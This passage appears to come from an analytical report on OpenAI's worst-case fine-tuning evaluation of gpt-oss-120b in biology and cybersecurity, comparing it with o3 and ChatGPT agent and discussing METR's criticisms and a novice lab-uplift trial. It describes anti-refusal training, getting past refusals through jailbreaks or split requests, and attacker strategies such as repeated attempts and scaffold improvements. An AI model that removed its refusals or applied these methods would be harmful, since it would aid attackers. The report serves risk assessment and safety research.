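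Readers could not have worked any of this out, or compared the Gryphon result with the other three, if OpenAI had reported only the first and last scores. On the other three tests the model answered from the start, so its gain of 7.7 points on tacit knowledge represents about as much new capability as the 9 points on the Gryphon questions, even though the total gain on Gryphon is nine times as large.

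The breakdown is approximate because each ingredient's contribution depends on what is already there. Browsing would have added almost nothing to the original model's Gryphon score, because the model would have kept refusing. It might also have added less than 4.4 points if the biology training had come first and taught the model some of the same facts. Wallace and colleagues tested one order, the one an attacker would most likely follow.

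### SecureBio's tests

Anyone who trains a model and also writes its tests may, without meaning to, prepare it for those particular tests. OpenAI's training data included exercises very like ProtocolQA and a question set by the firm that had helped write the Gryphon questions. Tests from outside the company are a useful check on this. OpenAI ran four with SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of new biotechnology:

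- The **Human Pathogen Capabilities Test** covers knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The **Molecular Biology Capabilities Test** has 200 questions on common laboratory methods.
- The **Virology Capabilities Test** asks about virology experiments that have gone wrong.
- **World-class Biology** has 70 open questions on matters that only a small number of experts know.

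The first three use a multiple-choice format in which more than one option can be correct, which makes guessing less likely to pay off.

The scores below come from the website Paper Notes, which transcribed the chart that Wallace and colleagues published. These scores are less certain than those on OpenAI's own tests.

| Version | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | Virology | World-class biology |
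|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.2 | 42.0 |
| Helpful-only with browsing | 54.2 | 48.5 | 38.2 | 49.6 |
| Helpful-only with browsing and biology training | 53.6 | 48.8 | 36.4 | 47.9 |

Browsing helped on two of the four tests, by 5.5 points on human pathogens and 7.6 on world-class biology. Biology training raised no score by more than 0.3 points and slightly lowered three. This suggests that the small gains from biology training on OpenAI's own tests came partly from familiarity with that style of question, or partly from chance. The result is mixed for a worst-case estimate, because gpt-oss may have had little more to learn about biology from fine-tuning, or OpenAI's data may have been too narrow to teach it.

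Virology is the only test where the score fell at both steps. According to the paper's text, the fine-tuned versions score about 3 to 5 points higher, on average, than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The transcribed scores match this on three tests, where the final version leads by 3.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points, but on virology it trails by 8.4. Either the average in the text leaves out virology or the transcription is wrong, so the virology column should be checked against the original chart before it is used.

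The human baseline for virology also depends on the version of the test. Experts averaged 22% on the original, which includes laboratory photographs. Because gpt-oss can't process images, OpenAI used only the 101 questions that don't need them, and the experts' average on those questions might differ. In the model card, OpenAI reports an older version of the test, with 350 questions and an average human score of 40%. A model that scored 38% would be far above the 22% average but just below the 40% average.

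SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model in ways that these four scores don't cover. According to the model card, it gave the model long biological design problems and tasks for AI agents, and had people try by hand to get harmful help from it. It concluded that the model generally did better than a version of DeepSeek R1 that had not been fine-tuned, but was less reliable than o3 and had less depth. Wallace and colleagues, who report only the four automated tests, say that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3. Both statements can be true, because multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model can complete a long task. The wider assessment tests abilities closer to what an attacker would need, but OpenAI has published only a summary.

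### Majority voting

An attacker can also ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, which requires only processor time. Wallace and colleagues tried this on the tacit knowledge test, where the multiple-choice format makes votes easy to count, and found that more votes did not improve the score.

Voting across repeated attempts improves accuracy on questions where a model's most common answer is right and reduces it where that answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and picks the same wrong option whenever it is wrong. Its average accuracy on single attempts is 50%. With a large number of votes, it will almost always get the first question right and the second one wrong, so its average is still 50%.

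Voting can therefore leave accuracy unchanged either because the model gives the same answers every time or because voting corrects some answers and spoils about as many others. Neither case would help an attacker who doesn't already know which answers to trust. However, the finding applies only to multiple-choice questions. Someone in a laboratory asks open questions and can try several suggestions to see which works, and a voting result on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how well that would succeed.

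### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about dangerous biology during pre-training. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful documents from the data, especially those on hazardous biology, and cut several biology datasets to about half their usual weight. If these steps had made the model much weaker in biology, an attacker might be able to restore the missing knowledge by training it on more biology text, and the fine-tuning results would then understate the worst case.

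Wallace and colleagues looked for such a weakness by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved in this way. The two models score about the same on general science and mathematics benchmarks, so if the halving had mattered, o4-mini should have been better at biology. To keep refusals from distorting the comparison, they gave o4-mini anti-refusal training with the same mixture of data. The two models performed similarly on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction did not bring easy safety gains, and that attackers may not get quick gains from putting the biology text back.

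The comparison shows that gpt-oss has no large and obvious gap in its biology, at least in the areas that OpenAI's tests cover. But the two models differ in more than their biology data, so this was not a controlled experiment. If some other difference made gpt-oss 5 points better at biology and the halving made it 5 points worse, the scores would still match. Isolating the effect of the halving would take two models trained identically except for their biology data. Training a full-sized model costs several million dollars a run, so few developers would pay for this, though they could do it with smaller models.

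The comparison also involves a fairly mild change. Halving a dataset's weight probably leaves most of its facts somewhere in training, since important facts tend to occur in many documents. Removing every document on a subject could have a much larger effect. Wallace and colleagues identify the halving as the difference between the two models and don't say whether the filters also differed, so the result shouldn't be read as a test of filtering in general.

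Wallace and colleagues did not try training the finished gpt-oss on the missing text. They accept that doing so might still bring gains, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The o4-mini result makes a large gain from the halved datasets look less likely, but the effect of the filtered documents remains almost untested.

### Where the paper and the model card differ

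The paper and the model card describe the same project but differ in some details, so anyone quoting a score should know which one it comes from.

OpenAI used the release version of gpt-oss-120b for the model card, while Wallace and colleagues evaluated a near-final copy. They say the two versions have similar capabilities but the numbers aren't exactly comparable. This makes little difference to the conclusions. But comparing a score from before fine-tuning in one document with a score from after fine-tuning in the other could be misleading, because a gap of one or two points could come from the change of version.

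The fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 are best read as tied on the tacit knowledge test, because a gap of about one point is too small to matter. In the paper's chart, o3 leads by 76.9 to 75.7, and OpenAI also names o3 as the highest scorer in the model card. A sentence in the paper instead puts the fine-tuned model one point ahead, but it is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier set of results. It is not good evidence that fine-tuning took gpt-oss past o3 in biology.

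Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus. These are different measures, and on the tacit knowledge test they were 17 points apart. The percentile is the more natural description, since nineteen people writing short answers in their own words don't produce an obvious most common answer, but neither document settles the matter. The fine-tuned model scored 28.2%, which is far below 54% under either description and also below the median expert's 42%. The distinction will matter more for a later model that scores between 50% and 60%, because its developer would need to know whether it had matched a strong individual or the combined judgement of nineteen scientists.

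The model card describes TroubleshootingBench as having 52 protocols with three questions each, or 156 in total. Wallace and colleagues explain that the experts answered only one question per protocol and that the models answered the same 52, so the precision of the scores depends on 52 questions rather than 156.

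## Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case in cybersecurity

OpenAI trained a second copy of gpt-oss-120b to break into computer systems. The cybersecurity tests put the model at a command line, where it types commands, reads the output and decides what to try next. It succeeds only if it gets past the defences, whereas the biology tests were scored on answers to questions.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

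A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle whose solution is a secret piece of text, the flag. The organisers hide the flag behind a weakness, such as faulty software on a server or a badly designed cipher, so finding it shows that the player exploited the weakness. A program can check the result. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI security agents, the program compares each submission with the true flag and allows three per challenge, which leaves little room for guessing.

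OpenAI took its challenges from public competitions. Its in-house expert sorted most of them into high school, collegiate and professional levels, leaving the rest uncategorised. OpenAI required every collegiate and professional challenge to involve at least two linked steps and not be solvable by copying a textbook example.

A cyber range is a small emulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole operation. It receives a goal and a login key, and has to make a plan, find the weaknesses and use them in the right order. OpenAI used five:

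| Range | Difficulty | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Online retailer | Medium | Move between several machines behind a shopping website, using a different weakness at each stage |
| Simple privilege escalation | Easy | Find a misconfiguration in a small network and use it to gain higher permissions |
| Basic C2 | Easy | Set up a channel for controlling an isolated machine |
| Azure SSRF | Easy | Get cloud credentials from a badly written web server and use them to reach another machine |
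| Taint shared content | Easy | Link several basic weaknesses in a mostly fixed order |

All five ranges, including those labeled easy, are harder than the CTF challenges but simpler than a real company's network. An easy range requires either deep knowledge of one kind of attack or a longer chain of simple steps, and the medium range requires both.

Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for either kind of test, but they expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges. They treat a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, but they don't treat a good score as proof of High capability.

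### Training without access to the answers

The training set contained 264 challenges from the high school, collegiate and uncategorised groups. OpenAI used the professional challenges only for the final test, so a better score there would mean the model had learned general skills. OpenAI reported no scores for the fine-tuned model on the high school and collegiate challenges because the model had trained on them.

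A model trained on only 264 challenges can start to learn the quirks of that set. Wallace and colleagues decided when to stop training by tracking the model's score on Cybench, a separate public benchmark, after removing a few challenges that overlapped with their own. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning other open-weight models for the same kind of task, reports that Cybench draws about 40 challenges from four professional competitions.

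The model had a web browser and a Linux terminal with common security tools installed. Competitors often publish their solutions after a contest, so the model could have looked them up. To prevent this, OpenAI had o3 search several times for every website with solutions or source code for the challenges, then blocked those sites. It also blocked any page containing a challenge's flag, and any page containing a challenge's name unless the name was an ordinary security term. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating through the browser.

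These blocks can't remove solutions the model memorised in pre-training. If it memorised any, its scores would overstate its skill, which is the safer error in a worst-case test. As in biology, the blocks may also lower the scores slightly by hiding useful material a real attacker could read.

### A small gain on challenges and none on the ranges

OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. On the professional set, the fine-tuned version scored slightly higher than the original, but the gain was within the confidence intervals and could easily be chance. Wallace and colleagues call these 95% intervals but explain in a footnote that they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they cover only the middle 90%. Proper 95% intervals would be wider, which would make the gain even less certain.

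The fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3, the model OpenAI used as the comparison for its risk claim. Wallace and colleagues write that every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and their abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference still says that the fine-tuned model "underperforms" it. In the model card, OpenAI calls the results "comparable". Both descriptions fit a three-point gap, but "comparable" is the safer reading because the whole test set had only a little over 100 challenges, and three points on the professional part would be a few challenges at most.

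No model solved any range unaided. OpenAI also ran the ranges with hints, giving the model a rough plan of the attack, but the paper and the model card contradict each other about the results. Wallace and colleagues report that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with hints. According to the model card, no model solved any scenario with or without hints, and OpenAI kept that sentence in a later web edition. The documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, but that doesn't explain the contradiction, because the claims cover all the models, not just gpt-oss.

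The result with hints matters because a professional attacker could supply the plan and have the model carry it out. OpenAI should say which account is correct.

### Why the training added so little

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, perhaps because CTF challenges are legitimate exercises, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove.

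Wallace and colleagues had another model classify the attempts and found that the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of them, even though OpenAI had trained it with a browser. Browsing turned up helpful information in 4%. If both figures refer to all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of the attempts in which the model tried it.

Most of the failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged the time limit on commands, wasted time on slow ones, or gave up early and guessed the flag. It had trouble using its tools, including parsing problems, dropped promising approaches and, on the ranges, made too little use of the hints. Wallace and colleagues regard these as failures of general agent skill, the ability to complete long tasks using tools. They were not surprised that more security training didn't fix them, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training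 in such skills before release.

### Whether the limit lies in the model or the scaffold

OpenAI used a basic scaffold, so this explanation doesn't settle how much better the same weights could do in a better one. A model that keeps running into a time limit may be bad at managing time, or the scaffold may not show it how much time is left.

Some of the reported failures look easier than others to fix with a scaffold, the software that runs around the model. A scaffold can stop a slow command, display a clock, correct a badly formatted instruction or reject a guess while time remains. It is harder to see how a scaffold could make a model identify a promising approach, though keeping a written list of leads might stop the model from losing track of one.

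Some evidence suggests a limit in the model. It was trained with these tools, so it could have learned how they behave, but it kept making the same kinds of mistakes. However, 264 challenges may be too few to change behavior learned in a much longer training run.

Other research suggests that the scaffold may have limited gpt-oss's performance. Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which a more elaborate scaffold that tracks progress and delegates parts of the task to other agents improved performance. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which reviews work on AI agents in CTF challenges, describes results in which better tool integration substantially raised scores on several benchmarks. These studies used other models, so the size of the gain for gpt-oss is unknown.

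A tester could separate the two causes by keeping the weights fixed and changing one part of the scaffold at a time. Suppose 40 of 100 failed attempts involve a time limit. If the tester doubles the limit and 20 of the 40 succeed, the original score reflected the set-up as much as the model. If only one succeeds, the model probably had a deeper problem. Wallace and colleagues list types of failure without saying how common each was, so readers can't estimate how much such changes might raise the score.

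OpenAI's results are best read as a measurement of gpt-oss in a simple scaffold, and they don't establish the limit of what the weights can do. OpenAI says in the model card that the scores are probably lower bounds because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Eric Wallace, the paper's joint first author, said the whole exercise aimed to estimate a rough "upper bound" on harm. For cybersecurity, the model card's description is more accurate, because a better scaffold needs no retraining and will work with every copy of the model.

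*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's CTF scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with a later model that November, so the challenges themselves did not cap scores at the earlier level.

### Other ways to raise the score

OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which gpt-oss learned to imitate successful attempts at the training challenges by an internal precursor to o3. Examples written by another model can be hard to learn from because the learner would have phrased each step differently, so in a second version gpt-oss first reworded the messages in its own style. Neither version improved the results.

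Another method changed how the model chose its actions without changing its weights. At each step, gpt-oss generated several possible next commands and selected the one it rated best. This improved performance only slightly. The method relies on the model to judge its own suggestions, and a model that abandons good approaches may also judge those suggestions badly. Outside reviewers had recommended using this kind of selection in all the evaluations, but OpenAI used it only for cybersecurity because it expected little benefit from wider use.

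The third method was to make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues report that none of the three methods raised the score by more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss to o3's level. For the third method, this claim needs to specify a maximum number of attempts, because each additional attempt raises the chance of at least one success.

### How pass@k grows with more attempts

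Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1%, this gives about an 11% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and about a 97% chance in 367.

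It is also much easier to check whether a break-in worked than whether an answer about biology is correct. An attacker can run hundreds of attempts and ignore the failures, since a success is usually obvious.

A benchmark's average score rises more slowly than the formula suggests, because its challenges differ in difficulty. The three invented benchmarks below all have an average success rate of 1% on a single attempt:

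| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 12 attempts | 367 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every challenge | 1% | 11% | 97% |
| 2% on half the challenges, 0% on the rest | 1% | 11% | 50% |
| 10% on a tenth of the challenges, 0% on the rest | 1% | 7% | 10% |

The first two benchmarks are almost impossible to tell apart at 12 attempts. By 367, the model has solved nearly all of one but has levelled off at 50% on the other, because more attempts don't help on challenges it can never solve. The model solves easy challenges early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

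Wallace and colleagues allowed for this slowdown by replacing *k* in the formula with *k*^α. Every attempt counts in full when α is 1, but each new attempt counts for less than the one before when α is smaller. They fitted *p* and α to their scores on the professional challenges and calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%.

The paper doesn't give the fitted values, but a made-up example shows how much α matters. If *p* is 7% and α is 1, a model needs about 19 attempts to reach 75%. If α is 0.5, it needs about 367, because 367 attempts count as only about 19 (the square root of 367).

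The estimate is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call their method naive. If they fitted the curve to the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI describes in the model card, 367 attempts is about 23 times as many as they observed. The formula also assumes that the score eventually approaches 100%. If gpt-oss can never solve some of the challenges, 367 is too low, and it may never reach 75%.

In the caption to their chart, they give the target as 50% and call it "professional human level", though they had no human baseline. They also write there that reaching 50% would take hundreds of attempts. If each attempt adds no more than the last, their formula gives a number for 50% that is no more than half the number for 75%, or about 184. The figure of 367 therefore probably refers to the 75% target given in the text.

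By the same arithmetic, the zero scores on the ranges don't rule out a low success rate. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. A model that could break into one range in 5% of attempts would fail all 30 trials about 21% of the time, yet an attacker who used it 12 times would have a 46% chance of at least one success. A model with a 5% success rate on every range would be very unlikely to fail all 150 trials across the five ranges, but one with a 1% rate would do so about 22% of the time.

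### Who can afford hundreds of attempts

The computing cost would not stop the attacker in OpenAI's threat model. The scaffold in *Cyber-Zero* runs through more than 300 CTF challenges in under five hours, and at that rate 367 attempts would take about six hours. With an open-weight model, no provider would see the failed attempts and close the attacker's account.

Wallace and colleagues think 367 attempts may be feasible for well-resourced attackers who work in private, for example by searching open-source code for flaws, but they expect that number to deter attackers who need to stay unnoticed on live systems. By the same formula, defenders with a 1% chance of noticing each attempt have about a 97% chance of noticing at least one of the 367, and one alarm may be enough to end the operation.

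This protection is weaker when the attacker can get a copy of the target's software, because they can make their failed attempts on their own machines and use only the working method on the live system. It is stronger when the weakness is in how one organisation set up its network, which an outsider can't easily copy. The pass@k estimate is therefore more worrying for attacks on widely used software than for attacks that depend on exploring an unfamiliar network.

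## From test scores to a claim about risk

The scores from fine-tuning don't by themselves show whether gpt-oss-120b is below High capability, because OpenAI has not published a score at which High begins. Wallace and colleagues instead compared the fine-tuned versions with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already classified. Their argument runs as follows:

1. On most tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scores no higher than o3.
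2. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High.
3. A model that scores no higher than o3 on these tests is no closer to High than o3 is.
4. Therefore, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b is below High.

Wallace and colleagues state the comparison with o3 and o3's classification in their abstract, but they don't say how scores relate to capability levels. They also say that they don't make the final determination of risk in the paper, which was the responsibility of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

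Comparing the model with o3 lets the developer give both models the same tests and similar tools, so a flaw in a test affects both scores. The developer also doesn't have to say what score would count as dangerous. But the conclusion can only be as reliable as the earlier judgement about o3.

### Whether the fine-tuned model scores at or below o3

For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from the hosted model by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. They did not fine-tune o3 for either domain, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous to a version of o3 with little more than its refusals removed.

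Fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly tied with o3 on tacit knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's three other main biology tests and on the professional hacking challenges. On SecureBio's four tests, the two models performed similarly on average. The scores are therefore better evidence that fine-tuned gpt-oss is not clearly above o3 than that it is below o3. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their margins of error are several percentage points wide, so the models could appear tied even if either had a small lead.

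In their conclusion, they write that the fine-tuned model remains below o3 "on average". An average can hide a dangerous strength, as these invented scores show:

| | Planning questions | Protocol debugging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, judged below High | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| New model, fine-tuned | 50 | 45 | 47.5 |

The new model scores below the reference model on average but 15 points higher on debugging. If weak debugging was the reason for the reference model's classification, the new model could be the more dangerous of the two. The gpt-oss results don't have this pattern, since the fine-tuned model trails o3 on both of OpenAI's debugging tests. Readers can check this only because Wallace and colleagues published the separate scores. If a developer reported just the average, readers would have to trust that it didn't hide a pattern like this.

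Some differences between the models don't appear in these scores. Unlike o3, gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory, where signs that something has gone wrong are often visual. It also makes up more facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 78% for gpt-oss-120b without browsing. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports 51% for o3, also without browsing. Both differences make gpt-oss less useful to a novice than its biology scores suggest, although browsing probably narrows the gap in accuracy. With browsing, o3's rate fell to under 5%, but OpenAI gives no matching figure for gpt-oss.

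### How far o3 stood below High

In biology, o3 was close to High, so a tie with o3 offers little reassurance if the margins of error are wide. When OpenAI released o3, it wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. In June 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

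By METR's count, o3 beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. But o3 may have been further from the threshold than this suggests, because some of those baselines were easy to beat. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored above the human average on the virology test. On tacit knowledge, o3 beat the 80th percentile of individual experts but not the experts' consensus. OpenAI also warned that the long-form questions were reaching saturation, meaning that models were scoring too well for the test to separate them.

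Even ProtocolQA wasn't a clear exception. In the original system card, the helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% on it, just above the median expert's 42%. On those figures, o3 had beaten at least one expert baseline on all four tests, and OpenAI still judged it to be below High. After OpenAI took further steps to keep answers from leaking into the test through the browser, o3's score fell below 42%. The rerun makes the judgement about o3 look safer, but it also shows how easily a score this close to a baseline can move from above it to below it.

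Comparison with o3 works better in cybersecurity. Pattern Labs, an outside firm, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In OpenAI's own emulated networks, o3 succeeded only when testers gave it part of the code for the solution. Because o3 is so far below the threshold, a three-point difference in either direction between it and fine-tuned gpt-oss matters little.

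### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary High

On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can research the web over many steps and operate a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time it had done so for any launch.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the decision to treat the model as High capability in biology as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the model was somewhat better than predecessors that were already near the High threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* records that the company made the same choice for gpt-5-thinking when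 it released GPT-5, two days after gpt-oss.

The table below compares three models with the expert baselines that OpenAI has published for the tests all of them took.

| Expert baseline | o3 | ChatGPT agent | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions, about 20% | Above | Above | Above |
| Older virology test, 40% | Above | Above | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, 63% | Above | Above | Above |
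| Tacit knowledge, 80% | Below | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA, 42% | Below, after the rerun | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA, 54% | Below | Below | Below |
| **OpenAI's classification** | **Below High** | **Treated as High** | **Below High** |

All three models beat the same baselines and fall short of the others, yet OpenAI classified one of them differently, so something other than these baselines must have decided the classification. ChatGPT agent did get the highest ProtocolQA score of the models OpenAI compared at the time, and it did better in some hands-on testing. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 across repeated runs.

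This result is relevant to gpt-oss because OpenAI also trained the biology version to search for and combine sources, partly with data from Deep Research, one of the products behind ChatGPT agent. An attacker might hope to reproduce the agent's advantage with such training. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was less reliable than o3, which is some evidence that OpenAI's testers did not reproduce that advantage.

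OpenAI may also have been inconsistent. It treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, even though it can monitor and withdraw that product. It can't withdraw gpt-oss, so one would expect it to be at least as cautious there. A possible defence is that the precaution was a response to progress beyond o3, which fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't clearly show. This is reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't make the argument in the model card or say whether it considered a precautionary High for the fine-tuned model. The defence also requires the threshold for precaution to fall between o3 and ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI itself describes the difference between them as incremental.

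### The unpublished thresholds

METR recommended, with high urgency, that OpenAI give clear criteria for classifying a model as High and justify them, including its use of ProtocolQA. METR reports that OpenAI had not published the criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would need to exceed, or the reasons for them. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. It added that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure.

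METR raised the point again after Wallace and colleagues published their paper. This time OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology. Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results, so that the results can't influence it. OpenAI didn't tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR considered the recommendation only partly addressed.

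The two replies are compatible, because a company can fix its thresholds in advance and still treat them as one input among several. Under the Preparedness Framework, a test result is an indication, and the final decision also reflects judgement about the rest of the evidence, such as how sound the tests were. Some judgement is useful, since a model might pass a test by finding leaked answers or fail one because its browser broke.

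But an outsider needs the thresholds to check the conclusion, because the same scores lead to different classifications under different rules. Fine-tuned gpt-oss would be High if a model had to beat the lower baseline on any two tests. If a model had to beat that baseline on every test, gpt-oss would fall short because it did poorly on protocol debugging. ChatGPT agent would also fall short under the second rule, so OpenAI went beyond that rule when it treated the agent as High as a precaution.

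OpenAI's answers leave several matters open:

- **The role of ProtocolQA.** OpenAI calls the test a required component of its assessment. This could mean that every model has to take it or that a model has to pass it to count as High. One outside recommendation was to drop the test from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that removal would leave a major gap.
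- **The date of the newest threshold.** TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added after the outside review, has the only biology threshold that the model card clearly labels as indicative. OpenAI doesn't say whether it set that threshold before or after seeing how the models scored.
- **What happens when judgement and thresholds disagree.** With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used its judgement to be more cautious than its evidence strictly required. It hasn't said whether judgement could also keep a model below High after it had passed the registered thresholds.
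- **Where safeguards enter.** If hosted safeguards had helped to keep o3 below High, the classification would not carry over to an open-weight model, which loses them on release. OpenAI's account of the o3 launch suggests that they did not, because it treats the capability level as settled before it turns to safeguards. Its reply to METR is less clear on this.

METR suggests that developers publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each release. Because new tests keep appearing, it also proposes a compromise in which developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. OpenAI could have done this for gpt-oss without revealing test questions or anything else useful to an attacker. Sharing a sealed copy of the thresholds with METR before the final scores came in would have answered most of the objection.

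### What a benchmark score says about uplift

Even with published thresholds, the argument would have to connect test scores to uplift for novices. OpenAI's biology tests measure whether the model can answer questions that experts wrote. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the procedure by hand. A model can do well on the tests and still be of little help to a novice who gets stuck at one of these steps.

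Seven biosecurity experts who tried a helpful-only ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, especially graduate students. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The model also gave some wrong details that could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

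These were opinions about what users might achieve. Measuring uplift requires giving two groups of novices a real task, with the model available to only one group.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science.

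Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using materials suited to a teaching exercise rather than a dangerous pathogen. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

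Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance. It was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

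The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result from such a trial is weak evidence of no effect.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit from AI access. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after the fact, and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

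### Why the trial doesn't settle the gpt-oss claim

On its face, the trial supports OpenAI. Participants with o3, which is at least as capable as fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests, finished no more often than people with a search engine. The internet-only group is also fairly close to the baseline in OpenAI's framework, which is the tools available in 2021.

But the trial can't confirm that o3 was below High, let alone gpt-oss. Participants could switch between models from three companies, so the result doesn't isolate any one of them. From 7 August they could also use GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High. If the null result proved that a model was below High, it would prove the same about GPT-5. Since OpenAI hasn't said how large a "meaningful" uplift is, nobody can say whether the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 is below that size, above it or spans it.

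The trial doesn't refute the claim either. It didn't show a large benefit from AI, and no participant used any version of gpt-oss. Hong and colleagues, citing Wallace and colleagues, caution against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk". Their participants used ordinary chat products, had about 156 hours at most and were not allowed to study at home. A determined person with a specialised model and no deadline might do better. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and didn't require participants to obtain materials, so novices outside the trial would face obstacles that these participants did not.

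Hong and colleagues chose the AI models for their trial partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and SecureBio's virology test, but the models did not give participants a large advantage in the lab. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, errors a beginner is unlikely to notice. This suggests that strong benchmark scores tend to overstate how much a novice gains, which is the safer direction of error for OpenAI's claim.

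However, AI seemed to help most with cell culture, where participants could get step-by-step instructions for a routine procedure. OpenAI's case that gpt-oss is below High depends heavily on the model's poor scores at finding mistakes in protocols. If novices benefit mainly from clear explanations of ordinary methods, a model that is bad at debugging could still help them. The evidence is a borderline result on a single task, so it is a reason to test separately how well the model explains procedures, but not yet to distrust OpenAI's conclusion.

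### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI assessed marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with open models that attackers could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). This assessment doesn't depend on o3 or on any threshold for High.

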